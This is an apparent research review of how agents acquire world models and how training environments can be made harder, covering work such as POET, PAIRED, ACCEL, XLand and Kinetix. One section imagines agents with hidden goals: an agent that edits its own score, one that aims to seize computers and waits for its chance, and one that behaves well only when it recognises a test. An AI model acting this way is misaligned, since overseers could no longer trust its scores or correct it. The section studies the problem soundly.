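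An agent needs causal knowledge to act well in new environments. For example, an agent might decide each morning whether to close the windows by checking a barometer whose needle usually falls before a storm. If a child pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that knows only this correlation will close the windows unnecessarily. To cope with such changes, it has to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and that the needle does not cause storms.

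Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider decisions that do not affect the environment, just as closing a window does not affect the weather. They then consider changes that directly alter one or more of the environment's variables. If we know the best policy after every such change, then for almost all tasks we can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects the agent's success. Policies slightly worse than the best give an approximate causal model. The theorem assumes the agent has a good policy for each change, so it does not explain how the agent would notice a change, such as someone moving the needle.

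Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change together, a model may predict the next state without knowing which causes the other, but that knowledge can matter when an agent intervenes on either of them. This supports moving agents between environments, as long as the designers score how well the agents act in them.

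All these theorems show what an agent must know if it acts well, but they don't show that a good predictor will act well. Someone who has memorised a map of London, for example, may be unable to drive. If anything, the theorems are a reason to score agents on many long goals from the beginning, since competence at those goals guarantees a world model.

### A better predictor can make worse decisions

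An agent with unlimited computing power, like AIXI, could use a perfect model to find the best action. Richens and Everitt also prove a limited converse of their theorem, showing that a causal model is sufficient to identify good policies and that, if the model is slightly wrong, the loss grows in proportion to the error. But finding a good policy can still be very hard. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game and fit on a page, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a strong player.

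The converse also requires every probability in the model to be nearly right. A low average error doesn't guarantee this, because a model that is very accurate about everything else can still be wrong about the one thing that matters.

This example is adapted from *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A factory robot has to choose between two machines. Each time a machine runs, it produces a part, which may be damaged, and each of its ten indicator lights comes on or stays off. Machine A produces an undamaged part 80% of the time, and each of its lights comes on 10% of the time. For machine B, the figures are 30% and 90%. The robot's model is so small that it can store only one probability per machine, which it has to use for the part and all ten lights.

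| | Probability stored for A | Probability stored for B | Average log loss per signal | Machine chosen | Undamaged parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to all 11 signals | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.44 | B | 30% |
| Model fitted only to the part | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.23 | A | 80% |

The model that predicts much better makes the robot choose the worse machine every time. Selection on log loss would keep this model and discard the useful one. Even a single light would cause the wrong choice.

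The problem disappears if the model can store separate numbers for the part and the lights. But the world is nearly always too complicated for an agent's model to represent fully. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images. If its capacity is limited, it may represent the background well and small moving objects poorly, because the background fills more of the picture. A robot trying to catch a ball needs a model that represents the ball more accurately than the background.

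*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. Training rewards the model for accuracy, but the agent uses the model to pursue a reward that played no part in the model's training. Wei, Lambert and colleagues report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has only one task, but critical when the environment changes. The pipeline changes the environment at every stage.

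Small errors can also add up over time. If a model's probabilities are off by one percentage point at each step, its forecast 50 steps ahead can be off by up to 50 points. Planning makes this worse because an agent that searches for the action with the best predicted result tends to choose actions its model overrates, much as agents can exploit errors in a simulator.

One remedy is to train the model and the policy on a single objective, as *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) does. Improving either one raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. The model learns to produce realistic changes, and the policy learns to avoid situations where the model's predictions are unrealistic.

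A more radical remedy is to choose between options without first predicting their outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues trained a system to choose which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. After training on 5,000 pairs of programs whose results were known, it chose correctly in 79.4% of new pairs, while general-purpose language models did so in 53–62%. The researchers also prove that predicting first and then deciding cannot beat the best direct choice based on the same information.

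That proof concerns the best possible direct choice, which a real network may not find. All 26 tasks in the test had also appeared in training, so the result does not show that the system could judge programs for an unfamiliar task. The system would also need new training to judge programs by a different standard, such as which used the least memory, while a good world model could help with both judgments. Training directly on a decision makes sense when there is only one and it is known, but general intelligence involves many decisions that nobody has listed in advance.

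### World models that develop from reward

Animals presumably developed world models because these helped them survive, since evolution did not select directly for accurate prediction. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tried to reproduce this process on a small scale in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*.

The researchers hid most of the environment from their agents. At each step, an agent received the real observation with probability p. Otherwise, it received one that its own internal network generated from the previous observation and action. The policy received no indication of which kind it was getting. The researchers trained the policy and the internal network together to earn more reward, using a simple population-based method, and never scored the network on its predictions.

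In one task, the agent moved a cart from side to side to swing a hinged pole upright and then balance it. The agents' internal networks had learned to fill in the frames the agents didn't see, so the agents succeeded most of the time when they saw only a tenth of the frames, and about half the time when they saw a twentieth.

These networks were useful even though they were often wrong. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a tilt, which is physically impossible without further pushing. A new policy trained entirely inside this network could still swing up the real pole, although the pole soon fell. In another task, agents moved around a grid collecting apples and avoiding fires. A typical network correctly predicted how the view would change only when the agent moved down or right, which was enough for the task. In a racing game, agents could drive with 70% of the frames hidden, but their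 networks tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in sight.

For the pole task, some of these networks were even better for training new policies than a network of the same size that the researchers had explicitly trained to predict. The advantage disappeared when they made the explicit predictor ten times wider. The factory example would lead us to expect this, because a small model benefits from ignoring whatever doesn't affect the reward, while a larger one has room to model that as well.

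The experiment shows that pressure to act well can produce a partial world model without rewarding prediction. But each model served one task. If the apples appeared only above and to the left, an agent whose network had never learned those directions would have to start learning again. Selecting agents for a single reward is therefore a poor way to give them general knowledge, and selecting only for prediction doesn't reliably teach them what matters for action. Scoring agents on both prediction and reward, across many goals, seems more promising than using either score alone, though Freeman and colleagues did not test it.

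### Reward first or prediction first?

Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them to earn rewards on tasks. *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that this order limits what the models can learn. Given lines such as "5 + 3 = 8", a model can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, which teaches it nothing about addition. Later training with rewards may fail to undo such habits.

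Han and colleagues tested this idea by giving language models easy programming problems in two deliberately awkward languages. The problems included printing two-letter words and sorting five items, which the models could do in Python. The prompt explained all the rules of the new language and gave examples. On average, the models solved 12% of the problems in one language and 29% in the other, Befunge. Most of them could print words in Befunge after seeing enough examples, but almost none could write a program to calculate factorials.

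These results are weak evidence against prediction as a starting point. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The best performer by a wide margin was o1, which first learned to predict text and then received extensive reward training. Its success suggests that reward training helps even after a model has learned to predict.

The researchers' second experiment compared the two orders directly, in Go on a small board. One agent learned only from winning and losing, while others began by predicting the moves of the top 100 players. The reward-only agent won every game against an agent trained only to predict. Against agents that had learned from rewards after predicting, it won 66% or 92% of the games, depending on how strongly a penalty held them to the moves they had first learned. So the penalty accounts for much of the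 difference. Han and colleagues concede that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up with the same policy. They add that language models need a restraint of this kind because they may otherwise learn to produce gibberish that earns a high reward.

People who favour starting with prediction reply that an agent early in training needs far more feedback than rewards can provide. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake and learning from reward as the cherry on top.

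This shortage of feedback doesn't arise in Go, because one of two random players always wins, so rewards arrive from the first game. In a language with 40,000 tokens, a random string of five tokens matches a particular answer about once in 10²³ tries. Han and colleagues accept that this makes learning language from reward alone infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols and gradually adding more. With ten symbols, a random string of five matches the answer once in 100,000 tries, which is frequent enough for an agent to start learning.

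Their plan therefore also needs graded environments, but it scores actions from the start. Learning to predict first makes more sense in richer worlds, where untrained agents would hardly ever earn a reward. The Go experiment suggests that designers who start with prediction should later let the agents move well away from what they learned as predictors.

### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

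Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, disputes the common assumption that natural selection favours accurate beliefs. The usual argument for it is that an animal that misjudges the world is likely to die. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, defends a contrary result called the "fitness-beats-truth" theorem.

The theorem compares two strategies, which *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* illustrates with a creature choosing a territory. A creature using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each thing it senses, treats that state as certain, and goes where the payoff would be highest. A creature using the "fitness-only" strategy chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff across all the states that might be real.

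Suppose green ground has a 55% chance of containing a pond worth ten points and a 45% chance of being a worthless swamp. Brown ground always contains a stream worth seven points. The truth strategy compares ten with seven and chooses green, which yields 5.5 points on average. The fitness-only strategy compares 5.5 with seven and chooses brown.

If X is the set of things a creature can perceive, the theorem gives the chance that the fitness-only strategy beats the truth strategy, taken over all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. It is at least

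(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of perceptions in the set. With 11 perceptions, this is 80%, and with 1,001, it is 99.8%. For the single-celled Euglena, which *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* uses as an example of a creature with only two perceptual states, the formula gives −1 and so guarantees nothing.

Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that perceptions resemble icons on a computer screen. A blue icon helps someone open a file, but the file is not blue. *Objects of consciousness* includes a critic's reply that seeing the truth improves fitness when a hungry tiger charges. *Fusions of Consciousness* rejects the reply's general assumption that seeing the truth must make an organism fitter.

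The Fitness Beats Truth theorem shows less than its name suggests. Its truth strategy discards all uncertainty, which a good predictor would not do. Its fitness-only strategy weights each payoff by the probability of the corresponding state of the world, so it needs accurate probabilities, which log loss rewards. The theorem also counts every possible payoff function, including ones with no sensible relation to food or danger. This resembles the averaging in the no-free-lunch theorems, and a similar reply applies.

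Designs that select only for survival or reward still have a problem. Evolution can average outcomes over many generations and leave the creature with a simple liking for brown ground, which lets it choose well without representing ponds, swamps or streams. As long as the creature's needs and surroundings stay the same, selection will not favour anything more accurate.

In evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues (2022), accurate perception regained its advantage when a creature's goals changed while its perceptual system stayed fixed. One reason is that accurate perception can require less information. Suppose a creature needs to judge whether a pool is suitable for drinking, bathing, hiding and 17 other purposes. A separate good-or-bad signal for each purpose takes 20 bits, while the pool's depth on a scale of 100 takes only seven. If depth determines the answer in every case, the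 creature can store the depth and work out the pool's suitability from that, including for purposes it has never had before.

The simulations and the theorems on competent agents therefore both suggest that varied goals create pressure for an accurate model, while a single goal may not. In the pipeline, designers could give each agent several goals in every environment and choose new ones for each round.

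### Agents that prefer dull surroundings

Selecting directly for prediction avoids the problem of agents that succeed without a model. But once the agents can act, they can lower their log loss without getting better at forecasting, by making the world easier to forecast.

In the toy pipeline, suppose one network watches a moving ball and loses 0.5 nats per frame, while another pushes the ball into a corner, where it stays, and loses 0.01. After 1,000 frames, their total losses are 500 and 10 nats. Selection would copy the second network, even if it was much worse at predicting how balls move. With more freedom, agents might switch off the lights, stay in an empty room or break anything that moved.

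This is the dark-room problem, which first arose as an objection to theories, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston's, that the brain works to minimise surprise. Critics asked why people don't look for a dark room and stay there if this is true. The usual answer is that living creatures expect to be fed, warm and active, so a dark room would soon surprise them. A starving person's hunger would be a large and growing error in their model's predictions.

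That answer works for animals because evolution has already given them needs. An artificial agent would have such expectations only if its designers, or earlier selection for survival, had built them in, and they would then act as a reward. The answer therefore requires scoring agents on more than prediction.

Designers could also separate acting from scoring by letting agents explore and then testing them all on the same recorded situations, which no agent had chosen. An agent that had spent its time in an empty room would do badly on this test. Designers could also make every agent predict the effects of the same pushes. These tests would restore the pressure to learn, but they would still not select agents that use their knowledge well.

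Rewarding agents for finding surprises instead could lead them to watch random static indefinitely, because it always surprises them even though it teaches them nothing. Rewarding improvement in their forecasts would work better, since agents can learn little from either static or an empty room.

### The same score can come from different aims

An agent that predicts and acts well may still not have the aim its designers intended. Selection acts on what agents do, so it cannot directly distinguish two agents that do the same thing for different reasons.

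In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, proposed a way to study what selection determines. A selection theorem describes the kind of agent that evolution, machine learning, market competition or a similar process will favour across a broad class of environments. It might show whether the agent has a world model or goals, what form they take, or how its parts fit together. Nayebi presents his own results as selection theorems.

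One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. In the long run, gamblers who always stake 20% of their wealth almost certainly end up richer than those who always stake any other share. If poorer gamblers drop out, those who stake 20% take over. Some might have calculated that 20% gives the best growth rate, while others follow a family tradition or feel comfortable with bets of that size. They all behave as though they want to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, but their bets don't show what any of them wants.

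Wentworth accepts that existing theorems leave large gaps. For example, some show that an agent that never wastes resources acts as if it maximises a single measure of value, but they often assume that the agent has no internal state, which is false of people and many trained networks. He hopes better theorems will eventually explain what goals are and how an agent represents them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies similar reasoning to motives in its behavioral selection model. In this model, a motive becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that training selects, whatever the motive is.

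Three agents in the pipeline could make equally accurate forecasts and take equally useful actions while having different goals. The first aims to do the tasks well. The second aims for a high score and does the tasks well to get one. The third aims to control as many computers as possible one day, and does the tasks well because only agents with high scores reach the next round. All three are equally likely to be selected. If the agents later got a chance to edit their own scores, the second would take it, as some current language models do when they game a test, while the third might wait for a better opportunity.

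More varied environments can reduce this uncertainty. If a robot always goes to a room that contains both a charger and a window, its behaviour does not show which one it is seeking. Moving the charger to another room would settle the question. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent's reward can be fully determined only from its best policies in several environments. The graded environments would already provide some of this evidence.

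However, this method assumes that the agent pursues its aim openly in every environment. Carla's agent could behave well whenever it recognised a test, and further tests would then select only for better recognition of tests. To detect such an agent, designers would need to examine its internal activity, as researchers did with the Othello networks. Those researchers could check their probes against the true position of every disc, but nobody has a similar record of an agent's aims.

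## How can environments be made harder at a pace agents can learn from?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that environments may limit progress towards general intelligence more than algorithms do. Training rewards a network for doing well on the tasks it is given, whether or not its skill carries over to others. The programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were each good at only one game, though these games had seemed to test general intelligence. If most environments have narrow solutions like these, a better learning algorithm may only find them faster.

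In Ngo's terms, if there are "easy paths" to general intelligence, many environments would lead a capable learner there through gradual improvement. If there are only "hard paths", few environments would, and designers would have to discover which features make the difference. Humans evolved in surroundings nobody designed, but this doesn't show that easy paths exist. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find a suitable environment in their own past, however rare such environments are. Ngo suggests imagining other animals with as many neurons as humans but no added energy needs or weight. He expects most species would evolve extra skills for their own way of life and never get as far as advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or cannot handle complex tools.

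One critic replied that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that learners still did badly in many existing games. Ngo accepted that his claim was weaker for the present than for the coming decades. He also said that GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had believed. Language models have become much more general since, but they learned from human text, so Ngo's argument is still a serious one for a pipeline whose agents start in simple artificial worlds.

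### The trouble with a fixed order

If designers moved every agent through the same list of environments on the same schedule, from easy to hard, a slow learner would reach worlds where nothing it tries earns a reward and stall, while a fast one would waste time on worlds it had already mastered. Agents could also forget earlier skills, just as some language models lost their ability to predict automata once they trained on text. Or they could specialise too soon, settling into a habit that works in the early worlds but holds them back later.

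*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes such a habit in a simulated two-legged robot. The robot learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, then kept tripping when stumps were added. After several hundred more rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump. The researchers' program then copied this robot back to the flat ground, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. A robot that kept the crouch scored 309 after the same amount of training. The robot had learned a skill on the harder course that improved its performance on the easier one, a benefit that agents would miss if they only moved forwards through a list of courses.

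POET, which comes from Clune's group, works like this:

1. Start with flat ground and one robot, controlled by a small neural network with random weights.
2. Train each robot on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered copies of its network and shifts the weights towards the copies that score better.
3. Every so often, pick courses on which the robot scores at least 200 and alter them at random. The changes affect the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the ground. A robot solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.
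4. Keep a new course only if its robot scores between 50 and 300 at the start, which excludes hopeless and trivial courses. Give priority to courses that differ most from the existing ones.
5. Regularly try the robots on each other's courses, and replace a robot if another does better.
6. When there are more than 20 courses, remove the oldest.

POET varies both the courses and the networks that control the robots, and scores the robots mainly on how far they walk. It pairs each course with a robot, and tries to replace that robot with one transferred from another pair. About half of these attempts succeeded. Without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

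Another experiment compared POET with a fixed order of courses. New robots trained on a sequence leading from flat ground to a course that POET had solved, with as much computation as POET had used. They often succeeded on target courses in the easiest of three difficulty categories but not in the two harder ones. Robots that trained on a difficult course from the start did even worse. On three such courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the robots learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

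This comparison favours POET, since every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The limits of 50 and 300 also depend on this scoring system, so another game would need different ones. And a middling score does not always mean a robot has more to learn, because on some courses even the best possible robot would do no better.

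### Regret

Regret deals with this last problem. It is the gap between the best score attainable in an environment and the score the agent gets. Here are three levels, meaning particular versions of an environment, such as individual mazes:

| Level | Best attainable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

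The agent cannot improve its score on the mastered level or the impossible one, so both have zero regret. Designers who choose the level with the highest regret therefore pick the one where the agent can improve, whereas choosing by lowest score would select the impossible level.

For a predictor, regret is its log loss minus the lowest loss attainable. If a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss in every frame, a predictor that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. This is the lowest attainable loss, so its regret is zero. A predictor that fits a false pattern and gives one side a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20. Its regret is 0.51, which falls to zero once it learns that the coin is fair. If another screen shows a ball that follows exact laws, the lowest attainable loss is zero, so a predictor with a loss of 0.5 has a regret of 0.5. A predictor with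 that loss on the ball that already knows the coin is fair can improve only on the ball, even though its loss on the coin is higher.

Because static has a high loss but no regret, this solves the "noisy television" problem, in which surprise-seeking agents keep watching static.

However, the answer works only for true randomness. The output of a computer's random-number generator also looks like static, but it follows an exact rule, so the best attainable loss is zero. An agent that cannot find the rule will have high regret however long it watches. Chaotic automata cause the same problem. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) therefore requires that the agent not only have room to improve but also be able to improve efficiently, and that what it learns in one level not conflict with what works in another. For example, if red doors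 were safe in half the levels and deadly in the rest, with no way to tell which was which, training on one half would undo what the agent learned from the other.

Designers usually don't know the best attainable score for each level. To find it, they would need the best possible policy for every level, and then they would not need to train the agent. So they have to estimate regret.

### PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a second agent to estimate what is possible. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. One builds mazes by placing the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles one by one. The other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to solve the maze several times. The estimated regret is

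antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score.

PAIRED trains a builder network to design mazes and two agent networks, the protagonist and the antagonist, to solve them. It rewards the builder and the antagonist for increasing the antagonist's lead in score over the protagonist, and rewards the protagonist for reducing it. An impossible maze gives the builder no reward because both agents fail. PAIRED keeps the three networks as they improve but doesn't store a collection of mazes.

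If agents score higher for solving a maze faster, the builder also has a reason to start with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails in both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The builder gets more reward from the short maze. Once the protagonist solves the short maze as well as the antagonist does, the builder has to make a harder one.

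The researchers compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a builder that simply tried to lower the protagonist's score. That builder tended to make mazes whose goal could not be reached. They then tested the agents, without further training, on two difficult mazes that people had designed:

| Training mazes | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Built to lower the agent's score | 10% | 0% |
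| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was clearly better, although its agents still failed most of the time and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, where each side responds to the other as well as possible, the protagonist minimises its largest regret over all the levels the builder can make. The protagonist will then solve every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that success and failure are clearly separated. However, networks that train against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

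### Level replay and ACCEL

The builder in PAIRED is hard to train because it places many objects before it receives any reward. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) avoids this difficulty by collecting useful levels instead of learning to build them. Before each episode, the method either draws a new level at random or replays one that the agent has seen before. It chooses among the old levels with probability

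P = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C.

P_S gives more weight to levels where the agent seems to have more to learn, and P_C gives more weight to those it has not played for a long time. The number ρ is the weight on P_C, and P_S gets the remaining 1 − ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and three levels account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total learning score. If the agent last played them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago, the replay probabilities are 55%, 29% and 16%. Without P_C, the third level would have had only 10%. The agent needs to return to old levels because their scores describe an earlier version of it, and it may since have improved or forgotten what it knew.

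One common learning score is the positive value loss. As the agent plays, it predicts how much more reward it will get. The score is the average amount by which outcomes exceed these predictions, with worse-than-predicted outcomes counted as zero. If the agent sometimes does better than predicted, it can probably learn to do so more often.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified the method to give it a guarantee like PAIRED's. The agent is tested on each new random level but trains only on levels it replays. It can learn more from less data because it doesn't train on levels where it would learn little.

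Random draws rarely produce intricate levels, so even this version finds it harder to supply a suitable challenge as the agent improves. Parker-Holder and colleagues address this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) with a method called ACCEL:

1. Start a store of simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Choose a level from the store and train the agent on it.
3. Edit the level slightly at random, for example by adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
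4. Let the agent play the edited level without learning from it, and estimate its regret.
5. Keep the new level if the estimate is high enough, and repeat. Levels with higher regret push out those with lower regret.

ACCEL applies selection to environments. It keeps levels with high regret and makes altered copies of them, while a single agent improves by ordinary training. ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes a level's regret only a little, so edits to a high-regret level tend to produce more high-regret levels.

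ACCEL's agents had a nearly perfect success rate in held-out mazes when the researchers excluded the best and worst quarters of the results, while the next best method, level replay, stayed below 80%. ACCEL also worked on POET's walking robots, reaching courses of comparable complexity on a single graphics processor with less than 0.05% of POET's training steps. A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. But Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run POET because it required so much computation, and similar courses do not prove that the two methods produce equally skilled robots.

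### What the estimates miss

When every attempt ends in success or failure, a simpler measure of a level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. This is zero for a level the agent always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to choose levels in a large world of physics puzzles.

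Some simple cases show where these estimates go wrong. In the lottery below, the agent wins one point half the time whatever it does.

| Level | True regret | PAIRED's estimate | Positive value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but no agent has solved it yet | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0 | About 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

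Luck raises all three estimates even when the agent has no room to improve. PAIRED's estimate is about 0.5 because the antagonist will almost certainly win at least once in several tries, while the protagonist wins half the time on average. The noisy television problem therefore returns when designers replace true regret with an estimate. Jiang and colleagues suggest averaging over many attempts to cancel out the luck, or modelling it separately. The selection method in *Kinetix* avoids the problem only because its worlds, unlike most realistic environments, contain no randomness after a level starts.

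The estimates also cannot distinguish a level that no agent has solved yet from an impossible one. POET and ACCEL deal with this by making small changes to levels that their agents can already handle. That works if a difficult skill has useful intermediate forms. For example, jumping over low stumps helps a robot learn to jump over high ones. If a skill is useless until it is complete, agents trained this way would probably not learn it.

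### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much larger space of environments called XLand, a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds for up to three players. A program generates the landscape, objects and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay out of sight. Other agents control the remaining players, so a task can also become harder as the opponents improve.

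The researchers trained a population of agents and adjusted the choice of tasks based on how well the agents performed. In population-based training, copies of better agents replace worse ones, with small changes to some training settings. Each new generation began by imitating agents from the previous one and then trained against opponents that included earlier agents.

Scores in different games aren't directly comparable. Holding a nearby ball for a minute may be easy, while catching a good opponent for a second may be impressive. The researchers therefore expressed each score relative to what is achievable in that game, and compared agents on their whole range of results, including their weakest games. They updated this scale as the agents improved.

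The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. It also experimented, for example by moving objects around until it recognised that it had met its goal. Training on a fixed mix of tasks produced a less capable agent.

Earning some reward is a low standard, though. A two-minute game is divided into 900 moments, and an agent receives a point for each one in which its goal is met. It could therefore earn some reward by meeting the goal for about an eighth of a second. The effect of further training is better evidence of transferable skill. Another 100 million steps on a new task, which took about half an hour, often improved the agent greatly, while agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps often failed completely.

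DeepMind's later agent, AdA (2023), could attempt an unfamiliar task several times and remember its earlier attempts. DeepMind reported that it adapted about as quickly as people did. This comes closer to testing the ability the proposal needs, which is learning quickly in a new environment. But the new tasks still came from the same kind of simulated world as the training tasks.

### Kinetix and newer methods

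Matthews and colleagues built Kinetix to include a greater variety of tasks than XLand. Its two-dimensional worlds contain circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which can form anything from a walking robot to a pinball machine. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Because the goal and the basic parts stay the same, one network can try all the tasks. The researchers trained agents on tens of millions of random levels and tested them on 74 levels made by people.

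Most random levels are trivial or impossible. The researchers discarded levels that were solved even when the agent did nothing, then used learnability to select from the rest. After five billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones without having trained on them. On the large levels, it improved slowly and unevenly. One likely reason is that more complicated random levels are more often impossible, so the agent can learn from a smaller share of them.

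In preliminary tests on Kinetix, level replay and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels, although both had worked well in mazes. A maze generator produces many variations on one task, but two neighbouring Kinetix levels may need quite different skills. Small edits may therefore not lead from one useful level to another, and the replay score may be a poor guide to what an agent can learn. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

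Training on random levels was still useful as preparation. One test level, Car-Ramp, requires a car to drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. An agent trained on many other levels solved it about 5% of the time on its first encounter, often enough that a little further training made it reliable. But general training made an otherwise unsolved level solvable in only 2 of the 74 cases, and it slowed later learning on at least one level.

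Newer methods still include level replay. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) chooses between random levels of varying length and stored ones, and scores them by how wrong the agent's reward predictions were. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses replay to choose which stored levels an agent sees again. Given the Kinetix result, designers should check that such a score beats random choice in their own environments before using it.

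### One generalist or many specialists

A system can keep producing new challenges and solve all of them without producing a generally intelligent agent, because different agents can solve different challenges. Evolution produced giraffes and caterpillars, which both eat leaves, but neither can feed the way the other does. Jiang and colleagues make this point about Clune's AI-generating algorithms, in which agents evolve together with their environments and might end up as a large population of specialists. POET has the same weakness, since each robot trains on one course and none has to master all 20.

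Under their definition of generality, agent A is more general than agent B on a set of tasks if A meets a required standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task where B meets the standard. Suppose there are ten mazes, and A can solve only the first nine while B can solve only the tenth. Neither agent is more general than the other, because A solves more mazes but fails the one B solves. Designers who select agents by average score would choose A and might not notice that they had lost B's skill.

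ACCEL trains a single agent on all the selected levels, so an agent that specializes in one course will have high regret on the others. Level replay adds some protection against forgetting by returning to levels the agent has not seen for a while. XLand uses a population of agents to search for new skills and passes those skills on through imitation.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies the single-agent approach to two-player games. His method, MAESTRO, trains a single student against a population of opponents. For each opponent, it stores the levels on which the student has high regret against that opponent. The levels are stored separately because the hardest level on average and the hardest opponent on average may not form the hardest pair. For example, an open arena may be easy against most opponents but very difficult against one that aims well from a distance.

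A single agent has drawbacks too. Its network must hold every skill, and training on one task can interfere with another. Training only one agent also loses some of the variety that helped POET, where a robot from one course could turn out to be the best on another. A reasonable design would keep many agents during the search but regularly combine their skills in one agent and test it on every task the population can do.

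### Beyond the designers' space

These methods have produced skills that work in new arrangements of familiar parts, but there is much less evidence that the skills work with unfamiliar parts. PAIRED's test mazes used the same blocks and movements as its training mazes. XLand's agents had never played capture the flag, but that game's goals used the same kinds of conditions as their other games. All 74 Kinetix test levels could, in principle, have come from the random generator that supplied the training levels. On Car-Ramp, an agent combined skills in a way that training on the level itself did not reveal, but the physics was the same as in training.

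Some of this narrowness comes from the information the agents receive. The main Kinetix agent is given the exact position, speed and other properties of every object, whereas a household robot has to estimate these from camera images in a three-dimensional world. Matthews and colleagues do not intend agents trained in their simulator to be transferred to real robots, but they hope that agents from much larger simulations could eventually adapt to real tasks with further training.

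Jiang and colleagues argue that learning in any fixed space of environments must eventually level off, however well a method chooses among them. As they put it, an expert Minecraft player cannot be trusted to drive a car. They therefore propose searching for whole new environments, written as computer programs. A blind search would mostly produce programs that do not run, and most of the rest would have nothing to do with any problem people care about. In simplified form, their proposed score for a new environment is

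learning potential + a × difference from environments already found − b × distance from real tasks,

where a and b are positive numbers that set the importance of variety and relevance. Without the second term, the search might keep producing the same kind of puzzle. Without the third, it might produce endless variety that never helps with anything outside the simulation. For example, a program could generate ever larger mazes and agents with ever larger memories. Each maze would be new and each solution would count as an improvement, but the agents would still only be able to solve mazes.

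This formula describes what designers want but not how to get it. Nobody has a reliable general measure of the distance between a generated program and a real task. If b is too large, the search may also reject strange environments that would have taught agents something useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding real-world data to simulations, or training agents on the internet because it keeps growing and is connected to what people do.

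Even then, agents could narrow their own experience. In their example, a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon and so visits it more often. It then collects more data about Amazon, gets better at using the site, and eventually stops looking elsewhere. Its score keeps rising while it has fewer kinds of situations to learn from. To prevent this, designers would have to find the websites where the assistant does badly and add them to its training.

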